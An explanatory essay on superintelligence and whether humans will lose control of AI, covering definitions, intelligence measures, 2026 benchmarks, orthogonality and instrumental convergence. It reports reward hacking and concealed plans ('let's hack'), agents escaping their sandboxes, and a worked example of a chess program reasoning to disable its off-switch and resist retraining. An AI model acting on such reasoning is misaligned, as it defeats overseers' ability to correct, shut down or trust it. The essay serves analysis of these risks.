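# Superintelligence and the argument that humans will lose control of AI

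## What do superintelligence and loss of control mean?

A superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds human intelligence in practically every respect. It could in principle be biological, but almost everyone who uses the word now means artificial intelligence (AI). Nobody has built one yet. Much of the interest in the idea comes from the claim that AI will exceed people in every respect and that people will therefore lose control of it. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) gives a short version of this argument, starting from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that roughly matches human ability across most cognitive tasks. The paper argues that an AGI could become a superintelligence, and humans could lose control of it, unless people deliberately limit its hardware and software.

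The claim that humans will lose control of superintelligent AI contains two vague terms. "Superintelligence" can mean AI that exceeds the cleverest person alive, or everyone working together. "Loss of control" can mean losing control of one computer program, or of the course of history. Writers have defined these terms differently since 1951, and the strength of the claim depends a good deal on which meanings one uses.

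### The idea from 1951 to 2014

Alan Turing, the British mathematician and computing pioneer, connected superintelligence with loss of control in a talk for BBC radio in 1951. If thinking machines were possible, he expected them to "outstrip our feeble powers" before long, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. People should therefore expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872). In another broadcast that year, Turing imagined keeping the machines subservient by turning off their power at strategic moments, and thought that humans would feel greatly humbled even if this worked. Readers still disagree about how far he was joking. He did not define a machine that surpasses people or explain how it would take over.

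In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that would far outdo "any man however clever" at every kind of intellectual work, a passage that Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* calls memorable. He believed that human survival depended on building such a machine early. Because designing machines is intellectual work, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and Good called the runaway process that would follow an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good was relying on the machine to explain how people might control it, which helps only if the machine is already cooperative.

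Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, considered what would happen if Good's proviso failed. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030, and thought that a machine of Good's kind would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also doubted that anyone could keep it confined. He argued that a prisoner whose captors thought a million times more slowly would surely, over some years of the prisoner's own time, come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to release. He didn't trust built-in rules either, because rules strict enough for safety would make the machine less able, and competition would favour unrestricted machines. These are arguments from analogy, and the prisoner story assumes that the machine wants to get out. But Vinge treated loss of control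 as the expected outcome, whereas Good had raised it in a proviso.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom broadened the definition. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly every area, and the areas it lists include wisdom and dealing with other people as well as creative scientific work. Social skills matter directly for control, since a machine that is good only at science has fewer ways of getting people to do things. Bostrom was more cautious than Vinge about control. He called it "a contentious topic" whether designers could guarantee obedience, or at least harmlessness, though he expected that people would probably go ahead without a guarantee. In a 2008 postscript, he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than half.

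Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the definition that most writers now use, which is that an intellect is superintelligent if it "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in "virtually all" the domains that matter to people. This is the sense to assume when a writer gives no other. The book also ties the definition to a detailed argument about control, and *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique, reconstructs the core of that argument. A system with enough of an intelligence advantage over its rivals would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a technological lead large enough for complete world domination. The danger comes from combining a fast rise to that position with goals that nobody can predict. The critique also objects that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a way that anyone could quantify. This is a fair criticism of the definition, since "greatly"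 and "virtually all" have no numbers behind them, and it is hard to say whether anyone could supply them.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. One of them, *speed superintelligence*, can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. Chen (2023), in *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, repeats the book's example of a human brain emulated on fast hardware. At ten thousand times the speed of a biological brain, the emulation could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, since four hours would give it about four and a half years of thinking time. At a million times, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day.

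A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many general domains, far exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. For example, a million copies of an AI model could each test a different candidate drug and share the results with the rest. Such a system does best on problems that split into parts its members can work on in parallel and check separately.

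A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind. The difference is usually compared to the gap in intelligence between people and other animals. Vinge had made a similar distinction earlier, asking whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life. He thought that most speculation about superintelligence considered only faster minds, and that minds smarter in kind were a better guide to what would come.

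*Superintelligence 5*, a chapter guide for a 2014 reading group on Bostrom's book, explains that he thinks each form of superintelligence could eventually lead to the others, so all of them could carry out the same tasks in the long run. But the differences seem to matter in practice for anyone trying to supervise such a system. The overseer of a very fast mind is short of time, and might cope if the machine paused. A pause might not help with a mind of much higher quality, because the overseer could fail to follow its reasoning however long they studied it.

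### How far above people?

The Singapore Consensus (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), a statement of AI safety research priorities from an international conference, uses AGI for AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) for AI that can do any cognitive work far beyond human level. A few writers deny that there is any gap between the two. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) argues that people have only a subset of the abilities that a truly general intelligence would have, so any true AGI would be superintelligent from the start. That follows if "general" means general without limit, but most writers mean something more modest.

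*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), puts AGI at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks and ASI above large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. AlphaGo does not qualify as ASI because it is superhuman only at the board game Go. The report illustrates the ASI threshold with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem using the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably outperform them, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The technology is limited to that of 2010 because the experts could otherwise build an ASI and have it solve the problem. An AI that matched human experts on all tasks without surpassing them would fall between AGI and ASI.

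This is a much more demanding definition than the older ones. Good wrote of "any man" and Bostrom in 1998 of "the best human brains", so both compared the machine with individuals. Bostrom's 2014 definition refers in effect to "the performance of humans", which could mean individuals or humanity as a whole. The choice matters a good deal to the claim about control, because an AI that out-thinks every individual still faces governments, companies and laboratories in which thousands of people divide up the work and use computers of their own. It might prevail anyway, but showing that would take more argument than the fact that it is smarter than any person.

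But the distance between the two bars could be short. Developers can copy an AI with its memory intact, as Genewein and colleagues point out, and the copies can pool what they learn far faster than people can. A developer with one system that beats one expert may soon have a million copies of it. It is unclear how much more capable a million copies would be than one. *Superintelligence 5* found little evidence on how much more intelligent human groups become as they add members.

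Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, said in a talk that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in the form of collective systems (Harvard Gazette, *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, 2025). In 1998, Bostrom had excluded companies and the scientific community from the term because they are not intellects and do many things much worse than one person. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. *Superintelligence 5* describes someone stealing chewing gum from a branch of Target, the American retail chain. The company reacts no faster than the employee at the door, and whatever cleverness the organisation has went into its procedures months or years before. Bostrom's usage seems more helpful for thinking about control, because much of what worries people about AI is the speed and unity that organisations lack. Weyl's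 usage is still a useful reminder that people already live with systems that can do far more than any one person, so superior ability alone cannot determine who is in charge.

### Control of one system and control of the future

The Singapore Consensus, by Tegmark and colleagues, has a workable definition of loss of control. It applies the term to scenarios in which advanced AI systems come to operate "outside of human control, with no clear path to regaining control". These include cases where people passively cede control and cases where AI systems actively undermine it in pursuit of their own goals. The paper gives AGI as its example of an advanced system, and superintelligence is not part of the definition.

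The other common reference is the International AI Safety Report, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) announced its second edition in February 2026. ASIS International, a security professionals' association, summarises the report's scenario as at least one AI system operating beyond anyone's control, where regaining control may be expensive or even impossible. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, such scenarios may occur if systems develop abilities such as evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans. Because the system must be beyond anyone's control, the
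 scenario excludes an AI that obeys a criminal or a dictator, which can do terrible harm but is a case of misuse. The definitions do not match exactly ("expensive" is a weaker condition than "no clear path"), and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models has another that covers a different range of outcomes.

"At least one system" also sets a low threshold, and losing control of one system is easily confused with losing control of society's future. In 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI escaped the isolated environments in which the company was running them and carried out cyberattacks. The company had failed to contain those systems, but courts, governments and OpenAI itself carried on as before. Losing control of society's future would mean that people could no longer decide major matters, such as who governs, where resources go, or whether to keep running the AI.

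Either kind of loss can happen without the other. An escaped program may achieve little before someone shuts it down, so someone persuaded that developers will lose control of an AI system still needs a reason to expect humans to lose control of the future. Bostrom tried to supply one in 2014 by arguing that one uncontrolled system becomes so dominant that losing control of it means losing the future. Humans could also lose control of the future while every AI system does as it is told, by handing over one decision after another until human choices no longer matter much. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment, and it fits the "passively ceding" half of the Singapore definition.

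### Agents, misalignment, capability and power

In this literature, an *agent* is an AI system that plans and acts over many steps towards a goal. Tegmark and colleagues add that it adapts and acts on its surroundings (by creating files, using the web or delegating to other agents, for example) with little or no human oversight. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent in this sense.

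*Misalignment* is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Scientists do not know what coherent goals, if any, today's systems pursue, and in practice researchers work mostly on behaviour. Misalignment can occur without superhuman intelligence. Tegmark and colleagues describe one system that found flaws in how its programming work was scored, produced the words "let's hack", and then passed the tests without solving the problems. When the developer trained it to avoid such plans, it learned to hide them instead.

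*Capability* is what a system can do when it has the means and permission to act, and *propensity* is how often and why it does so. People who assess the risk of losing control have to look at both. The capabilities that worry them most include evading oversight, persuading people, acquiring money and computing resources, carrying out cyberattacks, and doing AI research.

*Power* is the ability to bring about outcomes even when others oppose them. An AI might have every skill needed to run a hospital but no power over one until somebody gives it the accounts and the authority, or it takes them. Even an ASI would face physical and computational limits, and Genewein and colleagues stress that it would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. Anyone who argues from an AI's capabilities that people will lose control also has to argue that the AI would gain power.

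AI capabilities have risen fast enough to make the question a practical one in late 2026. Genewein and colleagues list AI results that include a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, a translation of a 500,000-line codebase into another programming language in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, with draft patches. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports that AI capabilities and behaviours that undermine control are now a major challenge in safety testing, and treats them as early warnings of loss of control. The systems involved are superhuman at some tasks but not yet general enough to count even as AGI by Genewein and colleagues' standard.

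## Can being more intelligent than people in every respect be measured?

One mind is more intelligent than another "in every respect" if it dominates the other, meaning that it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. Testing for dominance requires no overall score and no view about which tasks matter most, but one mind rarely dominates another. Neither a surgeon who plays no instrument nor a violinist who can't operate dominates the other, and the same is true of most pairs of minds. If two minds had even chances on each task, and each result were independent of the rest, one of them would win all of ten tasks in only one pair out of 512. With twenty tasks, this would happen in about one pair out of half a million.

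No AI could meet this standard if it were taken literally. For any program that always responds in the same way to the same situation, a programmer can write a game that runs a copy of the program and lets the player win only by doing something different from the copy. The program will always lose, while a person who happens to choose differently will win. The game is silly, but it shows that "every respect" has to mean every respect on some list. Bostrom's 2014 definition limits the list to domains that matter to people, and requires superiority in only "virtually all" of them. Someone still has to write the list and decide how many failures "virtually" allows.

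The alternative is to combine performance on many tasks into one score. This makes it possible to rank any two minds, but someone has to choose how much each task counts.

### The Legg-Hutter measure

The best-known attempt to choose the weights on principle comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They collected experts' informal definitions of intelligence and distilled them into one idea, an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They wanted an absolute scale. An IQ score gives only a person's position within a group, which is little use if some machines outperform others by many orders of magnitude. Their formula is:

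Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- **π** is the agent: anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions.
- **μ** is an environment, such as a maze or a game of chess, together with its rule for handing out rewards.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
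- **K(μ)** is the environment's complexity: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity because a very short program can print them. A trillion random coin flips almost certainly have no short description.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- **Υ(π)**, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

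Since there are infinitely many environments, they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. When asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everyone answers 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Since 10 is the correct answer on an intelligence test, people already score higher for using Occam's razor.

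A toy case shows how much an agent's score depends on the weights. Two environments have complexities of 1 bit and 3 bits, so their weights are 0.5 and 0.125. Agent A's expected rewards are 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.1 in the complex one. Agent B's are 0.5 and 0.9.

| Agent | Simple environment (weight 0.5) | Complex environment (weight 0.125) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.45 + 0.0125 = 0.4625 |
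| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.25 + 0.1125 = 0.3625 |

A ranks higher, although B is nine times as good at the complex task. Neither is better at both tasks. B would rank well above A if the tasks had equal weight, and would still rank higher whenever the complex task had more than half the weight of the simple one.

The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure complexity. Legg and Hutter point out that switching languages changes any complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, and they expect this number to be small for reasonable languages. But even a two-bit change matters here, because in a language that swapped the two complexities, A would score 0.1625 and B 0.5125.

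The measure captures part of what people mean by general intelligence. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learning program that repeats whatever has worked before.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, however, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes it hard to build a practical test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the formula.

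That objection seems especially serious for the question of control. Running a company or hiding a break-in from its security staff takes many bits to describe, so each adds almost nothing to the total. A defender could answer that an agent good at finding simple patterns of every kind will probably do well in complicated settings too. That may be true, but it is a prediction about how skills carry over, which the formula doesn't test.

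### Learning speed, percentiles and averages

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill with enough training data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it has had. Two systems that play a game equally well can therefore differ in intelligence if one needed ten hours of practice and the other ten thousand.

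ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the latest results from a series of tests built on this idea. ARC-AGI-3 gives players unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so they have to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and counted how many actions the median successful player took on each level. According to R&D World, every leading AI model scored below 1% when the test launched. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since scored 99.9%, and in one run it used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels.

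This result is striking, and ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep separating people from AI. But the score depended heavily on the set-up. Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with software that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. Astra was also compared with the median player, who is far below the best, and it still did not come out ahead every time. ARC Prize does not call the model AGI, because the games have fixed rules and closed goals that the real world lacks.

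*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades systems by comparing them with skilled adults. It rates depth of performance separately from breadth. A "competent" system reaches the median, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and a system at the top level outperforms everyone. A general system at the top level counts as artificial superintelligence (ASI). This comes closest to dominance, because a strong result in one area doesn't make up for a weak one elsewhere. But the standard covers a "wide range" of non-physical tasks without specifying all of them, and it compares the system with individuals, whereas Genewein and colleagues compare ASI with large groups of experts.

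*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. As Krakauer (2026) notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, the definition is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological model that sorts human abilities into broad and narrow groups. The score covers ten areas, including reasoning, memory and mathematics, each worth 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%, with almost nothing for storing long-term memories. The equal weights are easy to understand but hard to justify, because a system with no long-term memory could still score 90%, and many people would hesitate to call it 90% of the way to a human mind. The scale also stops at the level of a well-educated adult, so it can't show how far above people a system is.

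A narrower definition avoids most of these choices. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, compares two systems within one domain. Both get the same accessible knowledge and the same computing budget, and each submits a ranked list of hypotheses. The more intelligent system is the one whose hypotheses pass agreed tests more often, with extra credit for ranking the successful ones near the top. A laboratory could run this comparison. It also separates intelligence from knowing more and from having permission to do more, which ordinary comparisons mix together. However, the result applies only to the domain tested.

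### Does intelligence have a single scale?

Some critics think it is a mistake to rank minds at all. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. One of his examples is the squirrel, which can remember where it buried thousands of acorns. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, made a related case in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She warned against treating success at a narrow task as a step along a continuum towards general intelligence, and argued that human intelligence is closely tied to bodies, emotions and common sense.

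The forum post *Can someone, anyone, make superintelligence a more concrete concept?* raises the same doubt. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, likes to compare superintelligence to the chess program Stockfish, and the post calls it "laughably unrealistic" to extend superiority at chess to every action.

Kelly's conclusion is too strong. If one mind did better than another at everything on an agreed list, "smarter" would have a clear meaning without any single scale. His squirrel is still a good counterexample to loose claims about being smarter in every respect, since its better memory for acorns means that humans don't strictly dominate even squirrels. But humans don't need to be better at everything to have control over squirrels, since they decide whether the squirrels' wood stays standing.

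Whether AI abilities rise and fall together is an empirical question. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes two extreme possibilities: each benchmark, or standard test, measures an ability unrelated to the others, or a single general ability explains everything the benchmarks have in common. Psychologists have studied the equivalent question in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed a common factor, *g*, which typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores.

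Researchers have now run the same kind of analysis on AI models. They make a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, and calculate how much of the variation a single number per model can capture. These are the main results:

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variation from one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac (2024) | 591 | 12 | about 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
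| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that scores on all ten of its tests closely tracked a common factor. Earlier studies reviewed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) found average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73 between tests. The abilities of language models therefore do not appear to be wholly separate, at least on the tests that researchers commonly use.

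Krakauer's 90% comes from five tests, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Newer models tend to beat older ones on all five, which would be enough to produce a common factor. After Krakauer removed the trend over time, the figure fell to 77%, still well above the usual human range. In a separate analysis of four tests, one factor explained 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024, when developers began to specialise in reasoning. The later group contained only four models, so the drop is not good evidence that abilities are becoming less correlated.

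Krakauer also subtracts the common factor and finds that seven of the ten remaining correlations are negative, averaging −0.24, and takes this as a sign of underlying specialisation. Much of this negative correlation appears to result from the subtraction itself. When five tests contribute about equally to a factor, removing it leaves scores that nearly cancel out for each model, so the correlations must average around −0.25 whatever the models are like. The pattern of which tests still correlate positively, such as competition mathematics with graduate science, is more informative than the presence of negative correlations.

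A common factor in test scores also does not show what causes it. Ilić and Gignac prefer the term artificial general *achievement*, because the tests seem to reflect acquired knowledge more than the ability to reason about new problems. Krakauer adds that models learn from overlapping data and that developers aim at known benchmarks. Either could make scores rise together without any single underlying ability.

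Even when one common factor strongly influences every test score, one model usually won't beat another on every test. If scores follow a bell curve and one factor accounts for 75% of the variation on each of ten tests, one of two models picked at random would beat the other on all ten about 40% of the time. If the tests were unrelated, this would happen only one time in 512. The chance falls as more tests are added, to roughly 16% with a hundred.

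Another limitation is that these studies compare AI models with each other rather than with people. They show that a model which beats other models at mathematics will probably beat them at programming too, but this doesn't imply that a model which beats *people* at mathematics will beat them at everything else. Models could improve on every test while staying far above people on some and below them on others.

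### The uneven profile of 2026 systems

In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a proof via Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in the proof-checking language Lean, but does not cover it in detail. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

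AI also does well at some work that seems to need judgement. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments on eight open-ended AI research problems. A separate program wrote the code so that programming skill would not affect the result. The best human expert needed 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score. The uncertainty is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times, but the whole range favours the model.

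TasteVal also shows that how fast AI is pulling away from people depends on the measure used. The leading models' advantage in using computing efficiently has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their advantage in final performance on the same tasks has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up.

Models did much worse in another test of research judgement with a similar name. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Ten researchers had scored 135 AI-written proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and saw a clear difference in quality. Other researchers agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time. The models agreed with them between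 41% and 60% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. Only Anthropic's Fable 5 beat guessing by a margin that was hard to attribute to luck.

Models struggled partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 reached 69% on pairs written for different questions. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could also shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points.

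*TASTE* is not a clean measure of who has better judgement. Before discussion and filtering, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, so much of the subject is a matter of opinion. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that this was enough for a considered view from either side. The test also counts the researchers' preference as the right answer, so a model with better judgement would lose marks whenever it was right and they were wrong, and no test of this design could detect superhuman judgement. A mathematical proof is correct whoever finds it, which may be one reason the clearest superhuman results are in mathematics.

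Results on ordinary office work are similarly mixed. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. None met the institute's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its index of general capability. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very high in intelligence and very low in wisdom, because it solves extremely hard problems but then struggles to work out what the user wanted. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI".

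Ability can also be uneven within a single skill. Go programs had been far better than any person for years when Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, one of the strongest programs (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). The opponent won more than 97% of its games against versions of KataGo playing at a superhuman level, even though it was weak enough for amateurs to beat. It won mainly by building a ring of stones that KataGo misjudged until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and beat KataGo in 14 games out of 15 without a computer's help during play.

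KataGo's developers trained it against the trick, but the weakness proved hard to remove. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tried three defences, including repeated training against new attackers and a different kind of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none held up against freshly trained attackers, most of which found new versions of the same ring. So a program can beat every person who plays it normally and still lose to a mediocre player who knows its weakness. Even an extremely high average score does not reveal this.

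### Which versions of the claim can anyone test?

The claim that an AI is better than people at a particular task is testable if the tester specifies which people, with what tools and how much time. So is the claim that it is better across a list of tasks, which would be fairly convincing if the list were long and varied. A weighted score such as Legg and Hutter's can support a claim about overall ability, but people can always dispute the weights. One clear failure would refute the claim that an AI is better in every respect, but no number of successes could prove it, because there is always another task to test, or another way to challenge the system on a task it seemed to have mastered.

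The argument that people will lose control of AI doesn't require an AI to be more intelligent than people in every respect. An AI that could evade oversight, break into computers, persuade people and acquire money might escape control even if it were very bad at judging research proposals. Similarly, humans don't need to be better than squirrels at finding acorns to have power over them. The argument depends on whether the AI is far enough ahead in the few abilities that decide a conflict. Researchers can test those abilities one at a time, which is easier than measuring intelligence as a whole.

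But dropping "every" makes the argument harder to defend. If an AI were better at everything that mattered, people would have no advantage left, and it would be easy to see why they might lose. If it is better only at some things, people may still have an advantage somewhere, as Pelrine did against KataGo. Someone who expects people to lose control then has to explain why that advantage would not be enough, or why nobody would find it in time.

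## How does the argument from superintelligence to loss of control run?

An AI that could break into computers and manipulate people might never do either. The argument that people will lose control therefore has to explain what a superintelligent AI would aim at, as well as what it could do. Writers arrange the steps in different ways, but most versions come down to five premises:

1. People will build superintelligent AI.
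2. It will be an agent with goals.
3. Those goals will probably differ from the ones people intended.
4. An agent with such goals will have reason to gain resources and to resist correction.
5. It will be able to prevail over people who try to stop it.

If all five premises are true, people will probably lose control of the AI and of the future. Each premise depends on the earlier ones, so moderate doubts compound. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should put the chance that all five are true at about 33%.

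Superintelligence matters much more to some of these premises than to others:

| Premise | Does it depend on superintelligence? |
|---|---|
| People will build superintelligent AI | Yes, by definition |
| The AI will be an agent | No. Companies already run agents that fall far short of superintelligence |
| Its goals will differ from the intended ones | No. Training already produces unintended behaviour in weak systems, though people may find it harder to spot in a cleverer one |
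| It will have reason to gain resources and resist correction | Mostly no. It needs only enough foresight to see that it can't finish a task after someone switches it off |
| It will be able to prevail | Yes, or at least on a large lead in the abilities that decide a conflict |

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has a version of the argument that doesn't mention superintelligence. As Thorstad (2026) sets it out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, it starts from AI that is "relevantly powerful and agentic". To explain why anyone would use a dangerous system, it includes the premise that misaligned AI will be much easier to build than aligned AI and will still look attractive to deploy. Without this premise the argument would have a gap, since few people would knowingly switch on a machine with the wrong goals.

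People who reject the conclusion usually accept the same facts about present-day AI as those who believe it. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning behind 209 conclusions about existential risk from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. Optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agree about the current state of the technology but disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

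### Orthogonality

Bostrom (2012) defended the *orthogonality thesis*, which is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. Bostrom's best-known illustration is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Such an AI could understand why people care about other things without caring about them itself, much as a historian can understand a religion without believing in it.

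The word "almost" is necessary. Stuart Armstrong's *General purpose intelligence* defends the thesis but concedes that it is false if taken literally. For instance, an agent whose goal is to be an idiot won't stay intelligent for long. These exceptions are too odd to affect the argument about control.

A more important limit is that the thesis is only about which minds are possible. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* says that the possible designs include nice AIs as well as paperclip makers, and that the thesis does not predict which of them anyone will build. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* complains that writers on AI risk slide from "possible" to "likely". This is a fair complaint against anyone who relies on orthogonality alone to show that an AI's goals will be wrong. Orthogonality rebuts the idea that a sufficiently clever machine is bound to be good, but showing that its goals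 will be wrong also requires evidence about how developers train AI.

Thorstad describes two ways training can go wrong. Developers may reward the wrong thing, as when an agent that lost points for dry tomatoes it could see learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering them. Or the agent may learn a goal that works in training but not elsewhere. In one game, an agent learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were later plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

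Thorstad accepts that such errors will happen but thinks these systems are too simple for us to learn much from them about superintelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined an AI that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would do this, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. The refusal is good evidence against the old worry that a machine would take every instruction literally, but much weaker evidence about motives, because a system can know the right answer without acting on it. For example, the system that produced the words "let's hack" before cheating on its programming tests could presumably have explained why cheating was wrong.

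### Instrumental convergence and the chess computer

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and keep their goals intact. Bostrom developed this into the *instrumental convergence thesis*. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), he listed five means that such systems would share: self-preservation, keeping one's goals, becoming smarter, improving technology and acquiring resources.

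*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) retells Omohundro's example of a computer whose goal is to maximise its performance at chess. The computer works out that it would do better with more computing power, a secure electricity supply and a guarantee of its own survival.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the reasoning. A chess program wins 60 games a day, and its only goal is to win as many as possible over 100 days. On the second morning, its operators will toss a coin to decide whether to switch it off permanently. The program can spend the first day playing normally or trying to disable the switch. If it tries and fails, the operators will certainly switch it off.

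| Choice | Expected wins |
|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 60 + 0.5 × 5,940 = 3,030 |
| Try to disable it, with a 100% chance of success | 5,940 |
| Try to disable it, with a 40% chance of success | 0.4 × 5,940 = 2,376 |

The same calculation applies to a program that aims to lose as many chess games as possible, or to translate as many poems as possible, and it doesn't require a fear of death. A program that aims to win at chess would have a similar reason to prevent its operators from retraining it to play for draws, since it would then win fewer games, and to take over other computers on which it could play more games.

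But the result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the program's goal extends into the future. If the goal covered only today's games, disabling the switch would waste a day. The second is that the attempt to disable the switch will probably work. Below a 51% chance of success, the program does better by leaving the switch alone. A weak AI and a strong AI with the same goal could therefore behave differently, and good behaviour by the weak one would be little evidence that the strong one would behave well.

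### The case that Yudkowsky and Soares make now

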